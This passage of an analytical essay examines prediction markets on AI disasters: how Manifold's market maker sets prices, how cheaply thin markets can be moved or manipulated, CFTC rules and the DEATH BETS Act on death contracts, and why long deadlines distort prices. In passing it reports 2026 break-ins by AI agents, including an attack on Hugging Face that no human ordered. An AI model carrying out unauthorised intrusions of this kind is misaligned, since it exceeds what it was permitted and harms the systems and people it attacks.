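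Polymarket's trading totals may be too high. According to Paradigm's *Polymarket Volume Is Being Double-Counted* (2025), a common way of adding up trades counts both the buyer's and the seller's side, so a sale for $4.13 appears as $8.26. Even if we halve the figure for Musk's tweets, it is still about 4,000 times the total for the five AI markets.

### How the market maker sets a price

A trader on Manifold can bet without finding another person to take the other side, because a program called an automated market maker holds a pool of Yes and No shares and always offers a price. Manifold first matches a bet with any limit orders, which are standing offers from other users to trade at a stated price, and fills the rest from the pool.

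Manifold's *Maniswap* explains the mechanism with a simple version in which the number of Yes shares in the pool, *y*, times the number of No shares, *n*, must stay the same. The price of Yes is *n*/(*y* + *n*). Suppose the pool holds 3 Yes shares and 2 No shares, so the product is 6 and the price is 40%. A trader then bets $1 on Yes:

1. The market maker turns her $1 into one Yes share and one No share, since the pair always pays exactly $1. The pool now holds 4 Yes and 3 No.
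2. To bring the product back to 6, it gives her 2 Yes shares, which leaves 2 Yes and 3 No.
3. The new price is 3/(2 + 3), or 60%.

She paid an average of 50 cents a share and moved the price by 20 points.

The simple version wastes money when a market starts far from 50%. A creator with $100 who wants to start at 33% can put in 100 Yes shares but only 50 No shares, and the other 50 No shares go unused. Manifold's Yes/No markets avoid this with a weight, *p*. Users discussing liquidity on Manifold (2025) quote the full formula:

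*y*^*p* × *n*^(1 − *p*) = *k*

*P* = *pn*/(*pn* + (1 − *p*)*y*)

Here *k* is the constant and *P* is the price of Yes. According to Manifold's 2022 *Guide to Market Types*, *p* is the probability the creator chose at the start. All 100 shares of each kind can then go into the pool.

We can use these two lines to work out how far a bet moves the price. A bet of *M* on Yes raises the number of No shares from *n* to *n* + *M*, and the first line determines how many Yes shares stay in the pool. The bet therefore multiplies the odds, *P*/(1 − *P*), by (1 + *M*/*n*)^(1/*p*).

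waterlilly's market stood at 25% in May 2026, with liquidity of about Ṁ1,100. If it also started at 25%, the pool holds 1,100 shares of each kind. A bet of Ṁ100 on Yes multiplies the odds by (1,200/1,100)^4, or about 1.42, and the price rises to 32%. If the market started at 50%, the pool now holds only about 635 No shares, and the same bet takes the price to 31%. Had the price been 22%, as it was in April, the bet would have taken it to between 28% and 30%. These figures assume that there are no fees or limit orders and that nobody has added liquidity since the market opened.

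A bet worth about $1 can therefore change the forecast by six or seven points, twice the rise from April to May.

### The cost of moving a price

A market's total trading volume is a poor guide to how hard its price is to move. iter.ca's *Judge prediction markets by depth, not volume* notes that a market may have been busy months ago and had almost no trading since, and that traders can inflate the total by trading with themselves. The post recommends checking how much it would cost to move the price by two percentage points, because this shows how much other people are willing to bet against you now.

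The formula gives that cost for waterlilly's market, under the same assumptions as before:

| To move the price from 25% to | Cost if the market started at 25% | Cost if it started at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | Ṁ29 | Ṁ34 |
| 50% | Ṁ348 | Ṁ465 |
| 10% | Ṁ1,407 | Ṁ1,395 |

By iter.ca's measure, the forecast is worth about 30 cents. The table also shows that pushing the price up is much cheaper than pushing it down. A new user could double the price to 50% with less than half of the free Ṁ1,000, but could not push it down to 10% with the full amount. Yes shares are cheap when the price is low, so a given sum buys more of them. Most AI-disaster markets with high death thresholds have low prices, so one trader who expects disaster can move them further than a sceptic who bets the same amount.

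Past trading doesn't make a price harder to move. Manifold's *Does a market’s liquidity increase as more people trade?* explains that money from earlier trades is locked up in shares that other people hold, so it can't take the other side of a new bet. Manifold used to add Ṁ20 to the pool for each new trader, up to 100 traders, which gave popular markets more liquidity, but the 2025 discussion describes these payments as discontinued. A market that gains traders now becomes more liquid only if someone adds money to the pool.

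Even the liquidity figure can overstate the value of the pool in markets with several answers, such as Eterevsky's or Carlini's. ManifoldBot, a third-party tool, describes this figure as the amount of mana that people have deposited. In these markets *p* is always 0.5, and the site discards any shares that don't fit the current prices. In one Manifold user's worked example, with three answers at 80%, 10% and 10%, an extra deposit of Ṁ1,000 added only Ṁ377 to the value of the pool.

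### A price nobody has revisited

A copy of the Manifold page from 15 March 2025 showed Yoae's market on an accident with 500 deaths at 21%, with six traders and a total of Ṁ103. Manifold showed the same three figures nine months later, on 15 December.

If the yearly risk had stayed the same, the price should have fallen to about 16% over those nine months. Traders had most likely stopped checking the market rather than become more worried about AI.

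On an exchange where people trade only with each other, a neglected market can run out of offers, and readers can then tell that the last price is old. Manifold's market maker never withdraws its offer, so the page still shows a 21% chance, in the same format as a market that someone traded in a minute ago.

Correcting the price would have earned a trader almost nothing. Suppose Yoae's pool holds Ṁ100 and the true probability in December is 16%. A trader could push the price down to 16% by betting about Ṁ30 on No, for an expected profit of less than Ṁ1, or under one cent. With ten times the liquidity, the bet and the profit would both be ten times as large. This is why Manifold encourages creators to add mana to the pool. The site also lends mana to traders, but only against positions in markets with more than ten traders, so the three smallest markets in the first table don't qualify.

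### Whether more traders and more money help

Research on larger markets gives only mixed support to Manifold's view that markets with more liquidity are typically more trustworthy. Paul Tetlock's *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency* (2008) compared prices with outcomes for short-term contracts on sport and finance at TradeSports, a betting exchange. Prices in more liquid markets were no closer to the outcomes, and were sometimes further away. One possible reason is that naive traders' standing offers in a liquid market slow the price's response to new information.

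Clinton and Huang (2025), in *Prediction Markets?*, studied more than 2,500 political markets in the last five weeks of the 2024 US presidential campaign. They found that 93% of markets on PredictIt did better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. PredictIt was much smaller than Polymarket and limited each trader to $850 per contract. The ranking is evidence against the idea that more money always makes markets more accurate, but it doesn't prove that small markets are more accurate, because the sites asked different mixtures of questions.

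There is also a statistical reason to think a small crowd can do well. Suppose people's errors are similar in size and any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.3, because they read the same news. The typical error of an average of *N* people is then √(0.3 + 0.7/*N*) times one person's error. This is 65% for six people and 56% for 71. The extra 65 people barely help, because averaging cannot remove a mistake that everyone shares. If the errors were independent, the figures would be 41% and 12%, but independence is unlikely because forecasters of AI disasters have few incidents to learn from and mostly know the same ones.

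This argument works better for Samotsvety, which combined six answers on AI, than for a market with six traders. The latest bet sets the price in a thin market, not the average of its traders' opinions. If five people bet the price down to 10% and a sixth later bets it up to 40%, it stays at 40% until one of the others bets again. The accuracy of Yoae's market therefore depends on how many people would notice a bad price this month, which may well be zero.

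### Attempts to push the price

Manipulating one of these markets would be cheap. If the true chance in waterlilly's market is 25%, someone who pushes the price to 50% should expect to lose between Ṁ106 and Ṁ147, or about $1 to $1.50. They could then post a screenshot of a "market forecast" showing a 50% chance of an AI disaster this year. Whoever pushes the price back to 25% should expect to gain what the manipulator loses, so the attempt should fail if other traders are watching.

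In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) placed bets on Manifold to shift the prices of 817 markets in randomly chosen directions, then recorded the prices every hour. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later. Markets with more traders, more trading or an outside source of probabilities were harder to manipulate. Most AI-disaster markets have few traders and little trading, and the nearest thing they have to an outside source is another crowd's forecast.

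An earlier laboratory experiment, reported in *Information aggregation and manipulation in an experimental market* (Hanson, Oprea and Porter, 2006), had a more reassuring result. Prices were no less accurate when some traders had a reason to push them up. The other traders allowed for the bias when they decided which offers to accept. However, those traders were present throughout and had little else to do. Yoae's market had no similar protection, and a false price in April 2025 could have lasted until December.

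Bettors at risk of losing can also try to influence the ruling instead of the price. In March 2025, people holding Yes shares campaigned for a Yes ruling on a Polymarket question about a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States, although there was no final agreement. According to Astral Codex Ten, they chose a time when Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few people were voting. The market resolved Yes. On Manifold, the question's creator usually decides, so bettors would usually have to persuade only one person.

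## Why almost no real money is bet on AI deaths

Prediction markets registered with the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), handled more than $25 billion of trading in 2025, according to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). The five Manifold markets on AI disasters had attracted the equivalent of about $85. One reason for the gap is that Kalshi, one of the largest registered exchanges, refuses to list contracts on deaths. Its *Banned markets* page also rules out contracts on war, nuclear war, assassination, kidnapping, rocket explosions and missile strikes.

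People can bet real money on other AI questions. For example, Kalshi and Polymarket have both listed contracts on which company will have the best AI model by a given date. Those contracts don't pay anyone for a disaster, so most of the legal and moral objections to a contract on 100 deaths don't apply to them.

### The US rule

In 2010, Congress let the CFTC block event contracts (the legal term for a prediction market's yes/no contracts) that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity that breaks federal or state law. Under the statute, the CFTC "may determine" that such a contract is contrary to the public interest. The CFTC's Regulation 40.11, adopted in 2011, is stricter. Under it, exchanges "shall not list for trading" any contract in those categories. The law firm Milbank quotes both phrases in *CFTC Proposes a Comprehensive Framework for Prediction Markets* (2026).

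The regulation did not define the five categories, and people disagreed about what it meant for a contract to "involve" one. Another law firm, Cahill, describes the resulting disputes in *CFTC Event Contract Proposal Outlines the Way Ahead for Prediction Markets* (2026). In 2024, for example, a federal court overturned the CFTC's attempt to block Kalshi's contracts on which party would control Congress, ruling that elections are neither gaming nor unlawful.

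In June 2026, the CFTC proposed replacing the flat ban with a two-step test. It would first ask whether the event that decides who gets paid is itself terrorism, war or another listed activity. If so, it would decide whether the contract was contrary to the public interest. The CFTC approved a final rule with this test on 4 December, as Gayed (2026) reports in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*. The rule takes effect 60 days after official publication, in February 2027 at the earliest, and the 2011 ban applies until then.

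An exchange could use the new procedure to test a doubtful contract. The CFTC must begin a review within 10 days of the listing and can take up to 90 days to complete it, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026). Under the June proposal, trading could continue during the review, and the contract would stay listed if the CFTC missed its deadline. A contract on AI accidents could therefore trade for about three months even if the CFTC later blocked it.

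Congress may remove that option. On 19 November, the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act, which would ban contracts tied to death, terrorism, assassination and war, as The Block reports in *Senate passes 'Death Bets Act' to ban prediction market contracts* (2026). The House has until 3 January 2027 to pass it. The ban would apply to CFTC-registered exchanges, so it would not directly stop an offshore exchange from listing such contracts.

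### Which AI disasters the rule covers

Accidental death is not one of the five categories, so the CFTC's test depends mainly on how an AI disaster happens and much less on how many people die. The table applies the June proposal's test, as Cahill describes it, to six possible contracts.

| Event that would pay Yes | Category | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists use AI to kill 100 people | Terrorism | Blocked |
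| An army's AI-guided weapon kills 100 people | War | Blocked |
| A criminal uses AI to steal $1 billion | Unlawful activity | Blocked, as a specific crime under federal law |
| The year's total of AI-assisted frauds passes a stated number | Unlawful activity | Possibly allowed, as a broad statistic |
| An AI control system fails at a chemical plant and kills 100 people | None, if nobody broke the law | Outside the rule |
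| An AI malfunction costs $1 billion and kills nobody | None, if nobody broke the law | Outside the rule |

The two accidents are harder to classify than they look. If an investigation found that the plant's managers had broken a safety law, the CFTC would have to decide whether the contract paid out on the accident or on the offence. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 raise a similar problem. A person who deliberately broke into Hugging Face would have committed a crime, but it is less clear how to classify a break-in that no human ordered.

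According to Cahill, the CFTC's June proposal would require a contract on whether a political leader will be "out of office" by a certain date to count only lawful departures, such as a resignation or an election defeat. Otherwise the contract could pay out on an assassination. Most questions about AI disasters also cover several causes at once, so by the same reasoning, a contract on 100 deaths from AI would probably have to exclude terrorism, war and crime.

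Metaculus question 7814 already excludes most of these cases, so its wording is closer to something a US exchange could list than that of cc6, which covers deliberate deaths. But a contract with these exclusions would have a price that leaves out the risk of the excluded deaths. If traders gave a 10% chance to an AI accident with 100 deaths and the same chance to an AI-assisted attack on that scale, the contract should trade at about 10 cents, even though they saw a nearly 20% chance of 100 deaths from AI.

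The CFTC could also widen the rule later, because its June proposal keeps the power to add activities "similar" to the five on the list after public comment. The DEATH BETS Act would have a more immediate effect, because it adds individual deaths to the categories that Regulation 40.11 already covers, according to This Week in Gambling's *US Senate Passes DEATH BETS Act* (2026). If courts read that to include accident victims, the contract on the chemical plant would become illegal on registered exchanges, while the one on a $1 billion loss could still be legal.

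### What the exchanges refuse to list

Kalshi attributes its ban on death markets to being a regulated US exchange, but it also rejects other markets by its own criteria. On its page *Prohibited Markets*, it says it turns down proposals that might be in poor taste, easy to manipulate or without economic value. It could therefore reject a contract on an AI accident solely for being in poor taste, even if the CFTC would allow it.

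Even a ban on death markets leaves difficult cases. A Kalshi contract on the fate of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, reportedly drew $54 million in trading. Death is one way a leader can lose power, so a contract on whether he will lose power can cover his death without mentioning it. To keep such a contract without letting anyone profit from a killing, an exchange has to write separate terms for that outcome. A trader who correctly expects an assassination may then collect nothing, so the price reveals little about that risk.

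Kalshi contrasts itself with offshore exchanges, which it says list war and death markets without any surveillance. Kalshi competes with them, so it isn't a neutral source, and at least one of them has removed such a market after public criticism. In 2026, Polymarket listed a contract on when a nuclear weapon would next detonate. Traders put close to $1 million through it within hours before Polymarket took it down, as 404 Media reports in *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026*. Polymarket also removed the page, which it doesn't usually do with old markets. The Block attributes the decision to criticism on social media.

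The nuclear contract shows that demand for bets on catastrophe can be strong. But traders in any similar contract on AI would risk the exchange withdrawing it, perhaps just as an incident made it newsworthy.

### The case against these markets

John Curtis, one of the two senators behind the DEATH BETS Act, raises the simplest objection, that there should be no financial incentive to profit from terrorism, war or someone else's death. The law has long treated such bets differently from insurance. Britain's Life Assurance Act of 1774 banned people from insuring a life in which they had no interest. Life insurance compensates a widow for a loss, but someone who bets that an AI accident will kill 100 strangers would profit from their deaths without having lost anything.

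The objection to people holding Yes shares still applies even though every Yes share has a matching No share, whose owner profits if everyone survives. The No shares create a second problem, because someone who holds many of them has a reason to hide deaths or dispute their cause.

A contract might also encourage someone to bring about the disaster. A trader who could buy 1 million Yes shares at an average of 4 cents would pay $40,000 and receive $1 million if the event happened. An engineer who held those shares might cause the event just by skipping a test or leaving a known fault in place, and it might be impossible to prove that the lapse was deliberate.

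The temptation depends heavily on the size of the market. If the trader could buy only 25,000 shares at that price, she could gain at most $24,000, which is little reward for causing a disaster and risking prison. A market large enough to attract professional forecasters would also tempt saboteurs more. But anyone who can cripple a listed company's systems can already bet against its shares, probably for far more money, so an AI contract may add little danger. This argument is weaker for an accident at a private company or a public hospital.

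Insider trading seems the most likely abuse, because it doesn't require anyone to cause harm. Federal prosecutors charged an American soldier, Gannon Ken Van Dyke, with using advance knowledge of a US operation in Venezuela to bet about $33,000 on Polymarket. They say he made more than $400,000. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial was due to begin on 7 December 2026. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) warned the CFTC in July that government officials with inside information could easily abuse contracts on terrorism, assassination and war.

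Employees of AI companies have similar advantages. Someone at Hugging Face, for example, could have bought shares in a contract on AI damage before the July 2026 attack became public.

Some economists welcome insider trading in prediction markets because it makes prices more accurate. But an engineer who discovers a dangerous fault can bet on it instead of reporting it, and she makes more money if the fault stays secret until she has bought her shares. The CFTC argues that contracts on specific crimes can likewise reward people for trading on what they know instead of reporting it. The public could learn what to switch off from the engineer's report, whereas a price jump from 2% to 10% would only show them that something was wrong.

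### The case for them

The CFTC argues that event contracts are informative because their prices combine what many traders know and can respond quickly to news. If a real-money price for a deadly AI accident rose sharply, regulators could demand an inspection and companies could delay a release. Banning such a market does not make the accident less likely, and the best argument for allowing it is that an early warning might prevent the deaths traders are betting on.

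AI accidents also suit a public market better than crimes or military strikes do. The CFTC objects to contracts on a specific crime on the grounds that only the people planning or hiding it have any real insight. With AI accidents, an outsider can legitimately become better informed than other traders by studying incident reports, testing the systems and finding out where companies use them.

It is uncertain how much better a real-money price would be. The studies of TradeSports and the 2024 election markets give little reason to think that more money always makes prices more accurate. I expect real money would attract more research than Manifold's mana does, but nobody has shown that it would produce a reliable probability for an unprecedented event.

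The other benefit is hedging, which means using a contract to offset a possible loss. The CFTC says prediction markets let people hedge against many events that no traditional financial product covers. For example, a delivery company might lose $2 million if a widely used AI system failed. If Yes shares in a contract on a $1 billion AI disaster cost 3 cents each, the company could buy 2 million of them for $60,000. It would receive $2 million if a qualifying disaster occurred.

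This protection is imperfect. If the failure cost the whole economy $700 million, the company would still lose its $2 million, but its shares would pay nothing because the total was below the threshold. A contract on deaths would be a worse hedge, since a failure can stop every delivery without killing anyone. Hedging is therefore mainly a reason to have contracts on damage, while early warning is a reason to have contracts on both damage and deaths.

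### Would a contract on damage alone be acceptable?

A contract that paid out if an AI malfunction cost at least $1 billion would partly avoid the most obvious moral objection. No one would be betting directly on deaths, but many accidents on that scale would also kill people.

The legal position looks favourable. The CFTC proposed in October 2026 to explicitly include event contracts in the definition of a swap, a type of derivative it regulates. Legal 500's *CFTC Moves To Draw The Line Between Event Contracts And Casino-Style Gambling* (2026) explains that the existing definition already covers payments that depend on an event with "a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence", which clearly includes a $1 billion loss. State governments may still object, because many regard prediction markets as gambling. Their dispute with the CFTC is mostly about sports, but its outcome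 could determine who regulates other contracts too. A coalition of 44 attorneys general opposed the CFTC's rulemaking in November, according to The Block's *CFTC prediction market rules advance to White House review* (2026).

Removing deaths from the contract does little to prevent sabotage or insider trading, and it could make sabotage more tempting, because some people who would never risk killing anyone might be willing to cause an expensive outage. The CrowdStrike outage was an accident, but an employee who can release such an update could cause one on purpose.

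Catastrophe bonds already tie investors' returns to the damage from disasters. Buyers earn interest but lose some or all of their money if, for example, a hurricane causes losses above an agreed level. People accept these bonds even though hurricanes kill, partly because the insurers that issue them are covering real losses and partly because no one can cause a hurricane. With an AI contract open to the public, people could bet without having any losses to cover, and someone could cause the incident they had bet on.

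An exchange could reduce the risk of sabotage by basing the contract on total yearly losses instead of a single event. Suppose AI failures normally cost $20 billion a year and the contract pays out if the total passes $30 billion. A saboteur who caused a $1 billion outage would add only 5% to the usual total, so she could rarely be confident of changing the result. This design would also suit the CFTC, which prefers broad outcomes that an independent source can verify.

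However, the exchange would need someone to publish a trusted total, and the Hugging Face attack shows how hard it can be to estimate the cost of even one incident. The price would also measure something different from Metaculus question 7814, because thousands of small failures could push a yearly total past $30 billion without any one of them costing $1 billion.

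## Why forecasters may leave a wrong price alone

Even if an exchange did list a contract on AI damage, its traders would not necessarily keep the price accurate. A trader who spots a wrong price has to commit money to correct it, and if the question stays open for years, she can often earn more by investing that money elsewhere.

### The cost of waiting

At the end of 2025, Scrooge McDuck's questions about disasters before 2040 had 14 years to run. A trader might be sure that one of these disasters has a 5% chance of happening, and be able to earn 10% a year elsewhere, roughly the long-run return on American stocks. A No share would then have a 95% chance of paying her $1 after 14 years. Over that time, $1 invested at 10% would grow to 1.1^14, or about $3.80. The No share is therefore worth 0.95/3.80 to her today, or about 25 cents.

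A No share costs $1 minus the Yes price, so she should buy one only if Yes is above 75%. At a Yes price of 60%, she thinks the market overstates the risk twelvefold and still has no reason to bet. For a true chance *q*, a yearly return *r* and a wait of *T* years, the limit is

1 − (1 − *q*)/(1 + *r*)^*T*.

With two years left, the limit is about 21%. The table gives the limits for the same trader with more or less time left. The last column applies if the disaster is equally likely at any time before the deadline. A Yes share loses less value to waiting than a No share, because Yes pays as soon as a disaster qualifies, while No pays only at the deadline.

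| Years left | No is worth buying if Yes is above | The same, with 4% interest on shares | Yes is worth buying if it is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 15% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 41% | 28% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 63% | 46% | 3.2% |
| 14 | 75% | 57% | 2.8% |

These limits assume that she holds her shares to the end. If she buys No when Yes is at 60% and other traders bring Yes down to 30% within a year, she can sell for a 75% gain. So a price of 60% need not last, but correcting it pays only if other traders soon follow. That is unlikely in a market like Yoae's, where the price did not move for nine months.

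A Manifold trader's alternative is usually another Manifold market, and the best traders earn far more than 10% a year. In the comments on Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), a trader with a net worth of about Ṁ121,000 reported having made about Ṁ4,000 a month, or roughly 40% a year. At that rate, the two-year limit rises from 21% to 52%. The traders best able to recognise a wrong price therefore give up the most return while they wait for a bet against it to pay out.

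### Loans and interest

Manifold lends traders part of their stake so that less of it is tied up while they wait. Each day, a trader can borrow 1 to 3% of the value of her positions without interest, and she repays the loan when the market resolves or she sells.

*Problems with Manifold's Loan System* argues that the loans barely help. In its example, a trader who values mana 1% less for each day she has to wait bets Ṁ100 on a fair coin toss that settles in a week. The bet is worth −Ṁ6.8 to her without loans and −Ṁ6.6 with them. If Manifold paid 1% interest a day instead, the bet would be worth −Ṁ0.07.

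But loans make more difference over longer periods. At 1% a day, the trader gets back about 7% of her stake in a week and 97% in a year. I applied the same method to the 14-year question and find that daily loans would lower the limit from 75% to about 13%.

But a trader's free loans cannot exceed her equity (the value of her positions minus her debts), and her loans on any one market cannot exceed 5% of her equity. Once she reaches the overall cap, a loan on a 2040 question takes up credit she could have used on a market ending next month. One Manifold trader complained that a total cap without interest "just pushes people to invest in short term markets". Paying members can borrow more at 0.03% a day, but that is about 11.6% a year, more than our trader can earn elsewhere.

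Paying interest on positions compensates traders for the wait more directly. If a site pays the rate a trader can earn elsewhere, waiting costs her nothing and the limit falls to 5%, the true chance. Manifold introduced 5% annual interest in January 2026 but soon withdrew it, partly because users were creating fake markets to collect the payments. One trader had announced in advance that he would open a long-term market called "resolves YES" and keep his money there to earn interest.

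*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) reports that Kalshi pays 3.25% interest and Polymarket pays 4%. Polymarket pays it only in certain markets, which at launch were political and geopolitical. Even at 4%, our trader would leave alone a price of 55% on a question that resolves in 14 years.

### How much this distorts prices

The wait matters more to whichever side has to put up more money. Maresca illustrates this with a contract priced at about 20 cents. A trader who pays 18 cents for a Yes share worth 20 expects to gain 11%, while one who pays 80 cents for a No share worth 82 expects only 2.5%. If both must wait a year or two, the first may still think the bet worthwhile, but the second probably won't. With fewer people betting on No, the Yes price drifts up. When the Yes price is high, Yes is the more expensive side, so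 its price drifts down.

Waiting therefore pulls prices towards 50%. On Scrooge McDuck's ladder, it would raise the 7% for a billion deaths and lower the 78% for 100 deaths, flattening the curve. This effect, rather than traders' beliefs about AI, may explain part of the surprisingly high share of enormous disasters that those prices imply.

*Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) found this pattern in about 513,000 trades on Intrade, a real-money exchange that has since closed. Contracts trading at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and those at 80 cents paid out 87.4% of the time. In political markets, the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. The bias was stronger with more than 100 days to go, and trading volume made no significant difference.

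Page and Clemen also tested whether a trader could have exploited the bias. Buying every contract above 50 cents and selling every one below that price earned an average of 9.55%. A trader who discounted future money at 25% a year would have gained nothing, so the bias could persist even if everyone knew about it.

Their longest market lasted only 649 days. Maresca reports that extending their fitted curve to two years gives an error of more than 30 points on a 5% event, which is implausible. So we can't use their results to work out how much to subtract from a Manifold price for 2040.

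Maresca's own estimate is much smaller. He ran 400 simulated markets, each with ten traders played by a language model. The traders received noisy evidence about an event whose true chance was either 5% or 95%, and could put their money into shares or a safe asset. Moving the deadline from four days to two years increased the average price error by 0.72 percentage points, compared with about 6 in the theoretical model. Paying interest on money held in the market removed about 83% of the increase and raised the share of wealth that traders kept there from 17% to 62%.

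The simulation probably understates the problem for AI-disaster markets. Maresca prompted every trader to consider the market in each of ten rounds, while a Manifold trader first has to notice that a neglected market exists. He also left out cautious traders because they had rarely bet in the pilot runs. He suggests that some of the bias in older data reflects uncertainty about distant events, but uncertainty alone doesn't explain why 20-cent contracts paid out only 15% of the time, since traders who know little can still be right on average.

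Some evidence on longer horizons is more encouraging. *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2008) compared the Iowa Electronic Markets with 964 polls over five US presidential elections and found that the market was closer to the final result 74% of the time. But polls are measures of current opinion, not forecasts, so beating them is a fairly easy test. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) describes the research on market calibration as broadly positive but mixed.

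Psychology can also push up the probabilities given to unlikely events, even on sites where nobody has to commit money. People tend to give small probabilities too much weight. They also tend to start by dividing their probability equally among the listed options, and then adjust too little. The Carlini market has six bands of harm, so an equal split would give each about 17%. Three of its four highest bands stood at 5% and the other at 6%. Splitting the top band in two might well have raised the total for the largest disasters without any new information.

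### When nobody can collect

A bet on human extinction has a more basic problem, because a trader who is right about Yes will be dead before she can collect. Yes shares are worthless to her whether she thinks the risk is 1% or 50%. A No share pays in every future in which she can spend the money, so a patient trader should keep buying No until the price of Yes is close to zero.

Few traders are that patient. In June 2026, Accrue's *Manifold Creator* showed a market on AI wiping out humanity before 2100 at 14%. The market had 814 traders, about 11 times as many as Eterevsky's. A No share cost Ṁ0.86 and could pay Ṁ1 in 2100, a return of about 0.2% a year. A reply to Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* calls such markets "mana-weighted polls", which seems right because traders can express an opinion but gain almost nothing by correcting anyone else's.

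As a result, even obviously contradictory prices can persist. A commenter on a Manifold market on extinction from any cause pointed out that its price was lower than that of a market on extinction by AI alone. Normally a trader would buy Yes on the broader question, but here those shares could never pay her, because she would be dead if the answer turned out to be Yes.

A disaster with 100 deaths would barely affect whether traders get paid. A randomly chosen person has about a 1 in 80 million chance of being among the dead, and Manifold would almost certainly still be running. A billion deaths could shut Manifold down. Suppose a trader gives that disaster a 13% chance and thinks Manifold would have an even chance of surviving to pay. Counting only the outcomes in which someone gets paid, a fair Yes price is 6.5/(6.5 + 87), or about 7%, which matches the price in Scrooge McDuck's market.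 That price could therefore be about half the probability traders assign.

Yudkowsky tried to get around this with a Manifold market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030. If people are still alive in 2027, the market is voided, three years before anyone knows the answer. Someone who fears extinction can buy Yes and sell at a higher price if other traders become more worried. Her profit depends on their opinions, which are never checked against a final outcome.

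Manifold's rules on void markets weaken even that incentive. Suppose she buys 1,000 Yes shares for Ṁ130 at the start of 2025 and sells them for Ṁ200 a year later. If Manifold voids the market a year after that, it takes back her Ṁ70 profit. If she could have earned 10% a year elsewhere, she gave up Ṁ13 by committing Ṁ130 for the first year and gained only Ṁ7 from having the extra Ṁ70 for the second. She would have done better not to bet, even though she predicted the price correctly.

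In early 2025, Yudkowsky's market stood at 13%, while a market by Martin Randall on nearly the same question stood at 5%. Randall's market can pay No bettors, which would tend to lower its price. But the gap may also exist because Yudkowsky is famous for expecting AI to kill everyone, and his market attracts people who agree with him.

### Late scores on Metaculus

Metaculus forecasters don't commit money, so the 75% limit does not apply to them, but they have to wait for their scores. Suppose a forecaster now believes that question 7814 has a 60% chance of resolving Yes, but leaves an old forecast of 80% in place until it resolves. Under a logarithmic scoring rule of the kind Metaculus uses, she would score about 29 points more than if she had updated to 60% if the answer is Yes, and about 69 fewer if it is No. Her expected loss from not updating is about 10 points, but she may not learn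 the result until 2032. If she spent the half-hour she would need for the update on a question that ends next month, she would get a score within weeks.

A lack of feedback may discourage people more than losing interest payments does. One trader, replying to *Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* (2026), thought this was the main obstacle to long-term forecasting, and argued that most people aren't very sensitive to small differences in expected profit. He also wondered whether Manifold would still exist in 2029.

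Metaculus withdraws forecasts that people do not renew, so the community prediction on a neglected question comes to depend on those who care enough to return.

### Who chooses to answer

People who worry about AI have more reason to seek out these questions and keep their forecasts up to date. Suppose one Metaculus user in five is worried and would answer 80%, while the others would answer 10%. If everyone took part, the median would be 10%. But if the worried users were five times as likely as the others to answer, they would make up 56% of forecasters and the median would be 80%.

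*Manifold Markets isn't very good*, a forum post, warns that errors may not cancel out on a site whose users are too alike. It contrasts Manifold with Metaculus, which it says weights people by past performance, but Metaculus's community prediction weights forecasts by how recent they are instead.

Neither site shows how worried its forecasters are, so the evidence is indirect. The best comparison is between Metaculus question 21553 and the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts. The survey's threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion is easier to reach than Metaculus's 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, and its rules on cause are broader, so the experts should have given the higher probability. Their median answers imply about a 16% chance by 2031, while the Metaculus forecast was 40% in October 2025.

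This suggests that the 41 people on question 21553 were more worried than the experts, at least about the next few years. It doesn't prove it, because the experts answered seven months later and the 16% comes from multiplying two medians. Forecasters who are more worried than the experts aren't necessarily wrong. Superforecasters, whom the institute chose for their records on other questions, gave a higher probability than the AI experts for the period to 2050.

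In Page and Clemen's model, nobody interested only in profit would sell a long-dated contract near 0 or buy one near 1, so these contracts should not trade at those prices. People on Intrade did trade at those prices, and Page and Clemen suggest that some enjoyed gambling or wanted to use the price to send a message. If the cost of waiting drives profit-seekers away, such traders have more influence over the price.

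### What would help

**Shorter deadlines** give forecasters feedback sooner and limit how wrong any one price can be. A 5% risk spread evenly over 14 years is about 0.4% a year. On a one-year question, our trader would buy No if Yes rose above about 9%, so the price could not be much more than nine points too high. But 14 consecutive one-year questions priced at 9.4% would together imply a 75% chance of disaster, the same limit as before. Yearly questions are therefore much better for judging the coming year than for building a forecast for 2040.

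Questions about more specific incidents are easier to research and often resolve sooner. Manifold's *Will there be more than 1 year of more than 100 attributable* is a market on whether smaller AI disasters will come well before one that kills a billion people, and it can resolve only after the billion deaths. Traders could expect to collect on the alternative Rob Bensinger suggested in a comment, which is whether AI will directly cause a dramatic disaster with at least 100 deaths before it can do all the main kinds of work in a hard science.

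It is hard to infer the larger risk from forecasts of specific incidents. Rethink Priorities points out that using short-term questions this way partly replaces the original problem with that of working out which milestones predict the final outcome, and how well. We can learn little about 2040 from a forecast of ten small AI accidents next year unless we know how often small accidents lead to large ones.

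**Subsidised liquidity** makes correcting a price more rewarding and manipulating it more expensive, but it doesn't shorten the wait for a payout. In the 14-year example, a No share is worth 25 cents whether the pool holds Ṁ100 or Ṁ100,000, so the limit stays at 75%. Manifold warns that people who add liquidity should expect to lose mana. A sponsor with a fixed budget would do better spending it on questions that end within a year or two.

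**AI forecasters** seem the most promising remedy for neglect, since a company can rerun them every day however distant the deadline is. FutureSearch published an AI forecast that gives a 1% probability that authorities will shut down large parts of the internet before 2028 in response to an AI catastrophe, mainly because responders normally isolate the affected networks and a wider shutdown would be ruinous. Few people would spend an afternoon on that question. A drawback of such specific wording is that the probability depends much more on how governments respond than on how likely a catastrophe is.

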